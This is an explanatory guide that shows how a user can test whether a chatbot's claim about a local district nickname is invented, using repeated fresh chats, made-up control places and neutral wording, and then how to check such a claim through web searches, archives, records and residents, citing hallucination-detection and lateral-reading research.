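A user can ask a few more questions to test whether a chatbot is probably guessing. If the name changes each time the user asks, or the chatbot also gives a nickname for a made-up district, its answer deserves little trust. These questions can't show what people in Lower Quarry say, because every reply comes from the same model.

These tests are for answers the model gives without looking anything up, so the user should turn web search off first. With search on, five replies may all repeat one page and seem to confirm each other independently. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots decline to answer questions about invented things, probably because it finds nothing. But a search for a rare, real name may bring up a few pages, and the model can then make up whatever they leave out.

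### Ask again in fresh chats

The user types "What do locals call Lower Quarry in Tarnwick?" in five new chats and writes down the names. The chats have to be new because a model tends to keep its earlier answer when that answer is visible in the conversation, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. If the chatbot has a memory feature that carries information between chats, the user should turn it off.

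A model will usually give the same nickname every time if that name appeared on many pages in its training data, but its answers should vary if it is guessing among several plausible names.

#### Where the idea comes from

Manakul, Liusie and Gales turned this idea into an automatic test in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human markers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then generated 20 more passages on each subject and had a language model judge whether each new passage supported each original sentence. A sentence that few of the new passages supported was probably false.

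The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings of whole passages. With only four extra passages, the correlation was still 0.76, so five chats may be enough. A much cruder version scored each sentence by the word that appeared least often across the samples, and it rated whole passages better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. A user with five long answers can do something similar by looking for details that appear in only one of them.

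The researchers left out very obscure subjects and suggested testing places and objects in future work, so they did not test small districts.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* improved on simple comparison by grouping answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer because, given the question, each implies the other. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

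$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The entropy $H$ is 0 when all the answers agree, and with five answers it can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. *HalluScan* (2026) divides $H$ by this maximum so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

In the constructed example, five chats give "the Kilns" twice and "the Dip", "Quarry End" and "the Bottoms" once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so

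$$H = -(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 1.33$$

The table compares this with other possible results.

| Names in five chats | Entropy | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One name five times | 0 | 0% |
| One name four times, another once | 0.50 | 31% |
| One name three times, another twice | 0.67 | 42% |
| One name twice, three others once each | 1.33 | 83% |
| Five different names | 1.61 | 100% |

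A user can see without the formula that the Tarnwick answers disagree, but deciding which answers count as the same takes some judgment. In one of the paper's examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct date. A user should count "Kilns" and "the Kilns" as the same name, and treat any "I don't know" as a sign that the names in the other chats are guesses.

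The paper tested the method with ten answers per question, on five sets of questions and six models. It measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

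Disagreement isn't proof of invention. If residents really use three names for Lower Quarry, a well-informed model might give a different one each time.

#### When the same guess comes back

The test fails when one guess is much more probable than the others. "The Quarry" is an obvious short form of Lower Quarry, so a model could give it a probability of 90% even if its training data contained nothing about the district. Five chats would then all answer "the Quarry" 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). In the earlier made-up example, where "Kilns" has a probability of 12%, all five would answer "Kilns" only about once in 40,000 attempts. A low temperature setting also makes repetition more likely, and ordinary chat windows usually don't show that setting.

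Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, acknowledged in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered general-knowledge questions ten times each, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in every run.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks at these repeated errors separately. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all mean the same as the first. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, about as good as chance or worse, and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost automatically from the definition, since answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero.

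In these results, larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that changed when a question was repeated, but they gave the same wrong answer each time about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. Repeating a question may therefore expose a smaller share of a large chatbot's mistakes.

Recent evaluations report much lower scores. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 and got scores between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven kinds of task. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for methods modelled on SelfCheckGPT, though the paper presents a rival detector.

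The BNY result probably makes repeating a question look like a worse test than it would be for nicknames. The method counted two answers as the same if their texts scored above a set level of similarity. It scored 0.49 on summaries of financial texts and 0.50 on handwritten cheques, while a variant that took account of smaller differences scored 0.75 and 0.77. The original grouping had therefore missed differences between the answers, but a person will see that "the Kilns" and "the Dip" are different names.

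If all five chats agree, the user can ask a chatbot from another company the same question. Tan and colleagues found that two models seldom make the same error consistently. Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving one wrong answer. But those were science and trivia questions, and two models that have both learned to associate quarries with kilns might independently invent the same nickname.

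#### Why the origin story repeats more than the name

Agreement about the brickworks is weaker evidence than agreement about the name. Chakrabarti found that when one fabrication directly followed another, the second's semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than the first's. In the constructed figures, "brickworks" has a probability of 70% once "the Kilns" is in the text. If a user asks five fresh chats "Why do locals call Lower Quarry the Kilns?", there is about a 17% chance that all five will mention a brickworks, even though the story is entirely false. Repeating the original question is a fairer test because it contains neither the name nor the story.

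### Ask whether there is a nickname at all

"What do locals call Lower Quarry?" implies that it has a nickname. A more neutral version is "Does Lower Quarry in Tarnwick have a local nickname, or do people just use the official name?" Either answer fits this version, so the model can answer no without rejecting the question.

The best evidence for neutral wording comes from Jung and Gonen, who asked models about invented terms and invented named things, such as events and works. Six small models fabricated answers half as often when asked whether these existed as when asked what they meant. For the named things, the larger Llama 3 70B fabricated answers to 8% of questions about existence and 24% of questions about meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such gap for named things, so neutral wording won't help with every chatbot.

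If the model says "yes" and the user then asks "What is it?" in the same chat, the earlier "yes" can lead the model to invent a name, because a name is the obvious way to continue the text. It is better to ask for the name in a fresh chat and see whether it stays the same. Suggesting a name is also risky, because models often agree with suggestions.

A "no" doesn't settle the question, because a model might deny that Lower Quarry has a nickname simply out of caution. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that abstained most often on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

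### Ask about a district that doesn't exist

A user can test how a chatbot behaves when it has no information by asking about a made-up place, with a question such as "What do locals call Sallow Bank in Tarnwick?" The invented name should sound like the names of real local districts, and the user should check a map first in case it exists. If the chatbot replies that people call Sallow Bank "the Willows", it makes up nicknames when it doesn't know them, so the user has very little reason to trust its answer about Lower Quarry.

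Jung and Gonen's results support using made-up names in this way. The researchers compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common things, across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of thing. The rates for invented and rare things correlated at 0.76, compared with only 0.32 for invented and common things. A model that makes up answers about invented things is therefore likely to do the same with obscure real ones.

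How much an abstention tells the user depends on how often the chatbot fabricates. Suppose there is a chance $k$ that the model has learned Lower Quarry's nickname, and that it always gives the name if it has. If it invents nicknames for a share $f$ of the districts it knows nothing about, the chance that it has learned the name it gives is

$$\frac{k}{k + f(1-k)}$$

The table uses a constructed value of 10% for $k$, since few people write about small districts.

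| Share of unknown districts given a nickname | Chance that the model learned the name it gives |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |

If the chatbot gives a nickname for every made-up district, the user learns nothing from its answer about Lower Quarry. Even a chatbot that rarely invents nicknames may not have learned Lower Quarry's. A nickname it did learn could still be false if the source page was wrong.

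Asking about one made-up district can reveal that a chatbot invents answers, but one refusal doesn't show that it never does. A chatbot that invents nicknames for 45% of unknown districts will still abstain on five in a row about 5% of the time. Three or four made-up names are a reasonable compromise between effort and certainty. It's better to test each name in a separate chat, because the chatbot may detect an invented name more easily next to a familiar one.

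The test can also give false reassurance when the model has learned a little about the real district. Lower Quarry might appear in a bus timetable and a few house sales, but never with its nickname. The model might then decline to answer about Sallow Bank but recognise "Lower Quarry" and invent an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

### Invite "I don't know"

The user can also tell the chatbot what counts as a good reply, for example: "What do locals call Lower Quarry in Tarnwick? Give a name only if you are at least 90% sure. A wrong name is worse for me than no name, so 'I don't know' is a good answer." This message puts Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule in everyday words.

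Such instructions seem to help somewhat. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with four leading models, raising the stated penalty for errors nearly always made the models abstain more, though they still answered too often.

Milder instructions have had less effect. In Gao and colleagues' test on American counties, the models were free to express uncertainty, but without search they almost never declined a non-numerical question. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday even when told to answer only if it knew. Users therefore have reason to state the penalty for an error rather than just permit an "I don't know", though no study appears to have compared the two wordings on local names.

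The instruction may also stop a model from giving a real nickname that it learned from only one or two examples. For most users that is an acceptable loss. To see whether the instruction works on a particular chatbot, users can ask about the made-up districts with and without it. If the chatbot still calls Sallow Bank "the Willows" with the instruction, the instruction hasn't stopped it from inventing nicknames.

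### Check the parts of the story separately

"The Kilns, after the old brickworks that once stood there" can be true only if Tarnwick had a brickworks and it stood in Lower Quarry. The user can ask about each of these in a new chat, without mentioning the nickname:

- "What industries did Tarnwick have in the nineteenth century?"
- "Did Tarnwick ever have a brickworks? If so, where was it?"
- "What was on the land at Lower Quarry before the houses?"

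The open question about industries is the most useful, because a model can't answer it just by agreeing. If the replies mention weaving and a harbour but never bricks, or put the brickworks on the other side of town, the model probably invented the story.

Researchers have built automatic versions of this. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes chain-of-verification, a 2023 method in which a model checks its answer before giving the final version. A person asking the questions by hand has the advantage of being able to start a new chat, which keeps the original story out of the model's input. In Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments, GPT-4 usually rejected its false justifications when given them in a new session.

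The work on semantic entropy includes a closer test. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. The researchers split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers measured how well the new answers agreed with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

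Asking a model directly whether its answer is true has some value for errors it repeats every time. Tan and colleagues found that, on these self-consistent errors, a model's own judgment of its answer beat semantic entropy in seven of eight comparisons, with scores between 0.53 and 0.75. But they used the probability that the model gave to the word "True", which chatbot users normally can't see.

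Checking questions work less well for places that the model has no information about. GPT-4 had learned enough arithmetic to reject a false multiplication, and its training data probably included the Wikipedia pages of the people in the biographies. A model with no information about Tarnwick may answer yes when asked whether the town had a brickworks, because many old towns did. If it answers yes to such questions 60% of the time, it will confirm a false story on three questions in a row about 22% of the time.

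A true detail doesn't prove that the nickname is real. Tarnwick may have had a brickworks in Lower Quarry even if nobody ever called the district the Kilns. Contradictions are therefore more informative than confirmations.

### Why tone, detail and length don't help

Many users will judge the answer by how it sounds instead of testing it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well that works by showing 301 people in the United States answers from three language models and asking them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from academic multiple-choice tests and trivia quizzes, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up for the trivia questions.

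In the first set of experiments, people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

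The researchers then told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted "sure" much more than "not sure", and long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length didn't help them judge whether an answer was right. Readers told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference too small to mean much.

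The answer "the Kilns, after the old brickworks that once stood there" may seem more reliable than "the Kilns" alone, even if it isn't. Each added detail is another claim that could be false.

A hedge is not a much better guide. The models in the experiment wrote "I am not sure" because the researchers had told them to, regardless of their internal probabilities. If a user asks a chatbot to be careful and it replies "I'm not certain, but possibly the Kilns", the hedge may come from the request rather than from low internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

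All three models are now old, and few participants were experts in the subjects. But a user asking about an unfamiliar town is in much the same position as most participants, because they lack the knowledge to check a fluent answer.

### A short order of use

An ordinary reader doesn't need every test for every name. This order puts the quickest and most revealing ones first:

1. Turn off web search and memory. In a new chat, ask whether Lower Quarry has a nickname, and add that "I don't know" is better than a wrong name. If the chatbot says it doesn't know, stop there and treat the question as open.
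2. If it gives a name, ask about a made-up district in the same words, in another new chat. If the made-up district gets a nickname too, ignore both answers.
3. If the chatbot declines to name the made-up district, ask what locals call Lower Quarry in five new chats. If the names differ, don't use any of them.
4. If all five agree, ask a chatbot from another company, then check the parts of the origin story in separate chats.
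5. If the name survives all this, treat it as a lead and don't repeat it as fact until someone or something outside the chat confirms it.

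## Checking a local claim outside the chat

To find out whether anyone in Lower Quarry says "the Kilns", the user has to look for written uses of the name, then ask people who live there. A web search takes a couple of minutes, while asking residents takes longer but is usually more conclusive.

### Search for the name with the town

The user should search for the nickname in quotation marks and add the town, as in "the Kilns" Tarnwick. Without the quotation marks, the search engine may return pages about pottery. A second search, for "Kilns" "Lower Quarry", can find any pages that connect the name with the district. It's best to skip any AI-written summary above the results, because it may treat the nickname as real without evidence, as the chatbot did.

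People also shorten and misspell local names. *Toward a Critical Toponymy Framework for Named Entity Recognition* (Brunila, LaViolette and colleagues, 2023), a study of 47,440 Airbnb listings in New York, includes "wb" for Williamsburg among its examples. The user might therefore also try "Kilns estate" or "the Kiln".

The next step is to open every promising result, along with any page the chatbot cited, and search for the name with the browser's find function. The sentence containing it has to show that people use the name for this district of this town. A street called Kiln Lane, or a block of flats a developer named The Kilns, would match the search without showing what anyone calls Lower Quarry.

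### Leave the page to judge it

Suppose the search finds a site called "Hidden Tarnwick", with a page claiming that locals call Lower Quarry the Kilns. Rereading the page won't show whether its author has ever been there. Professional fact checkers use lateral reading: they leave an unfamiliar page almost immediately and open new tabs to see what others say about the site, its owner and its claims. The page is weak evidence if the site belongs to a letting agency that publishes near-identical pages about 200 towns, but more credible if a retired Tarnwick postman runs it.

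The idea comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study of how 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluated live websites. The historians and students often trusted features that anyone can fake, such as an official look.

Students can learn lateral reading, though many still don't use it successfully afterwards. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who were taught lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course from the same four instructors. The first group had three class sessions on the method, three more practising it, and three online assignments. The table shows how many students in each group both read laterally and judged the material correctly in the final test.

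| Problem | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph used as evidence | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Source of a claim | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| Dubious science or medicine | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Fake news | 43.7% | 1.1% |

Even the taught students succeeded on only about one problem in four. People may easily believe they have checked a page when they have only read it. Before the course, students in both groups said they made such checks between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% had done so and reached the right answer on at least one problem.

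Other experiments also found gains. In *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), 3 of 87 students read laterally before an online course and 67 did afterwards. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), 271 students in a school district who had six one-hour lessons improved significantly more at judging credibility than 228 who had none.

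The benefit varies a lot. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The 14 on lateral reading had a moderate average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, but the researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.34 to 1.44. Across all the teaching methods, teaching improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

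A more recent trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, found only small improvements, some of which could have been chance. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the trained groups from the control group.

None of these studies involved local nicknames, and lateral reading has an extra weakness with those. Many people have written about a national news site or a famous fake photograph, but probably nobody has checked what "Hidden Tarnwick" publishes about Lower Quarry. The user may learn who runs the site and still not know whether the name is real.

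### Archives, records and forums

Some of the best local material doesn't appear in an ordinary web search. A local-studies librarian may know of newspaper cuttings, old maps or recorded interviews that aren't online. The table shows what the user could learn from finding "the Kilns" in each kind of source.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper archive | Somebody printed the name by a certain date | Whether residents used it or only outsiders did |
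| Library or historical society | People used the name in the past, or a brickworks stood in the district | Whether anyone uses the name now, and whether it came from the brickworks |
| Council records | Officials used the name, or a resident used it at a meeting or in an objection | Whether it is common in everyday speech |
| Residents' forum | Somebody uses the name in conversation | How many others do, and whether the post was a joke |

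A neighborhood name printed in a newspaper may not be one that residents use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Philadelphia Badlands’ label on Google Maps latest controversy over neighborhood names* (2019) quotes the paper's own 1991 story about "a place narcs call the Badlands". That story attributed the name to drug police, so it isn't proof that locals used it. The paper later told its writers to avoid the term outside quotations because many residents found it insulting.

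Official records can also contain names that locals don't use. Detroit's Department of Neighborhoods named an area "Buffalo-Charles" after a street junction. Model D's *Mapping Detroit* claims that no resident has ever used or heard of the name, but doesn't say how many people were asked. The name had still appeared in the news by 2023.

The brickworks is easier to check than the nickname. Wijegunarathna and colleagues note that gazetteers from before the digital era often described a place's history and industries, which modern ones mostly leave out. An old gazetteer or a large-scale map might show whether Lower Quarry had a brickworks. If it did, the story is possible, but the user still needs evidence that the nickname came from the brickworks.

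### Ask people who live there

Residents are the best authority on what they call the place. It is better to start with an open question, such as "What do people call this part of town?", and mention the Kilns only afterwards, because some people will say they recognise a suggested name just to be helpful. A user who suspects this can also ask about a made-up name, such as "the Lanterns", and give less weight to anyone who recognises that too.

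The open question is also better for a residents' forum, because a post asking "Is Lower Quarry called the Kilns?" puts the two names together on a public page where a search engine or chatbot may later find them.

How much a few answers prove depends on how common the nickname is supposed to be. If a share $u$ of residents use it, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen residents do is

$$(1-u)^n$$

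If 30% of residents said "the Kilns", there would be only about a 3% chance that none of ten randomly chosen residents used the name. If 5% said it, the chance would be about 60%. If none of the ten uses it, that is good evidence that the name isn't common, but only weak evidence against its use on one street or in one generation. The people a visitor meets aren't a random sample, so it helps to ask older and newer residents on different streets.

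Residents are less reliable about where a name came from. Ten people may all say it came from a brickworks because they heard that story at the same school.

### Many pages, one source

Several websites can agree because they copied one another. Websites copied neighbourhood names this way long before chatbots, and online maps did much to spread those names.

In 2003 Arthur Mullen, president of the Detroit advocacy group Cityscape, mapped 97 of the city's neighbourhoods. *Where Did All These Neighborhood Names Come From, Anyway?*, a contributor's post on HuffPost, reports that Google Maps copied the names and that many other sites then copied Google. Mullen's misspellings revealed the copying: "Van Steuban" for Von Steuben and "Fishkorn" for what the post gives as Fiskorn also appeared on Flickr, Yelp and Trulia. Somebody who looked up Fishkorn on all three sites would have seemed to confirm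 the name three times, though all three were repeating Mullen's mistake.

Model D disputes part of this account. It says the names that annoyed people on Google Maps came from a data company, Maponics (now Precisely), which also supplied property sites such as Zillow. Model D has an interest in criticising other maps because it promotes its own, made from residents' submissions. But in both accounts, many sites draw on a single supplier. Model D adds that Precisely downloads the city's own data, so a name like "Buffalo-Charles" can spread from one city department to property sites across the web.

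Residents of other cities have also objected to neighbourhood names on Google Maps. In 2018 it relabelled three San Francisco neighbourhoods as "East Cut". Businesses such as Uber adopted the name while residents objected, according to The Conversation's *What if Google tried to rename your neighborhood?* In Buffalo, Veronica Hemphill-Nichols found in 2008 that Google Maps called her neighbourhood "Medical Park" instead of the Fruit Belt. When she complained, city planners said they hadn't asked for the change (Dewey, 2019, *Fruit Belt fights for its name*).

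The Tarnwick user can look for the same signs of copying. If three pages all have "after the old brickworks that once stood there", they should count as one source. A shared misspelling or an identical boundary on a map also suggests copying. The user can also ask how each page's author could have known.

A copied or invented name can become real. A residents' association named Detroit's West Village in 1974, and East English Village got its name in the 1990s after a poll of residents. If enough people in Lower Quarry picked up "the Kilns" from property advertisements, the claim that locals use the name would become true, but the brickworks story would still be false.

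#### Check when the name first appeared

Checking when a name was first used helps rule out pages that repeat a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A page that used "the Kilns" for Lower Quarry well before then almost certainly didn't get the name from a chatbot, though a few companies were already selling AI writing tools. If every mention is more recent, the user should look for a source that doesn't depend on the web, such as a resident who remembers the name from childhood.

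A page's owner can change the text later and leave the printed date as it was, so the date alone doesn't show when the name was added. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, so the user can check whether an old copy already contained the name, though a scanned newspaper is better evidence.

Users can also check when a claim first appeared. A nickname taken from a vanished brickworks should be decades old, so it would be odd if nobody had written it down before 2023. The same gap would be even odder for a hot spring, and the tour company's page about the supposed one at Weldborough dated only from July 2025. An early date rules out a chatbot as the source, but the claim may still be wrong, as with the mistaken name "Fishkorn", which has been in circulation since 2003.

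### What it means to find nothing

How much an empty search means depends on how likely it was to find the name if the name were real. Let $p$ be the chance that the nickname is real before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would find a real one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the nickname is real becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the user starts by giving "the Kilns" a 30% chance of being real. The other figures below are also constructed.

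| What the chatbot claimed | Chance of finding a real name | Chance it is real after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A few older residents say "the Kilns" | 10% | 28% |
| Most people in Tarnwick say it | 50% | 18% |
| It is on shop signs and the town holds a yearly Kilns Fair | 90% | 4% |

In the first case, the search provides almost no evidence, so "unverified" is the only fair description of the claim. In the last, finding nothing is strong evidence against the claim, because shops and a fair would leave traces online.

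A named source makes the claim easier to test. Suppose the chatbot says that the *Tarnwick Chronicle* explained the nickname in June 1974. If the library has every issue from that month and none mentions the nickname, the citation is false. The user should look through the pages as well as search the scans, because the software that turns old print into searchable text makes mistakes. A false citation is also a good reason to doubt the nickname, but it doesn't prove that nobody uses it.

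Several empty searches are weaker evidence against a local name than they seem, because they can all fail for the same reason. A name that people only use in speech will be missing from the newspaper, the council minutes and the forum. Property advertisements may be especially uninformative about outlying districts. Brunila and colleagues found that New York hosts on the fringes of the city mentioned their neighbourhood's name much less often than hosts in central areas.

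Even a denial from local people can leave something out. In August 2018, a reporter asked about two names on Google's map of Los Angeles, "North Highland Park" and "Silver Lake Heights". Residents and city officials had never heard of the first, and a councilman's office said the second wasn't a real place. LAist's *Google Created LA Neighborhoods That Don't Exist, Then Deleted Them. What Gives?* called both names fictitious and reported that they disappeared from the map within days.

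LAist's follow-up, *Google Maps' Phantom Neighborhoods Are Confusing Southern Californians*, reported that readers had then pointed out "Silver Lake Heights" on a federal map from the 1920s. The name wasn't a recent invention, and the officials' answer was evidence only about the present. The old map doesn't show that anyone uses the name today or that Google took it from there.

### Confirmed, unverified or contradicted

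The user can now choose one of three verdicts. The name and the brickworks story need separate verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence about the name | Evidence about the brickworks story |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Several residents from different households call Lower Quarry "the Kilns" without prompting | Records show a brickworks there, and an early source connects it with the name |
| Unverified | Searches find nothing, or only pages that may share one source | A brickworks existed, but nothing connects it with the name |
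| Contradicted | A good range of residents don't use the name, or use it only for another district | Records show that the name is older than the brickworks, or that the site never had one |

There is no agreed number of residents needed to confirm a name. Model D describes a map of Detroit that shows a name only if at least four people have submitted it, and four is a sensible minimum for a small district too. An old newspaper story can add support, but on its own it shows only that the name was used in the past.

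In the hypothetical Tarnwick example, a user who asks ten people on different streets will hear "Lower Quarry" every time. That is enough to contradict the chatbot's claim that locals generally call the district "the Kilns". A user in another country whose only evidence is a web search that found nothing can only call the claim unverified, and should leave the name out of anything they publish.
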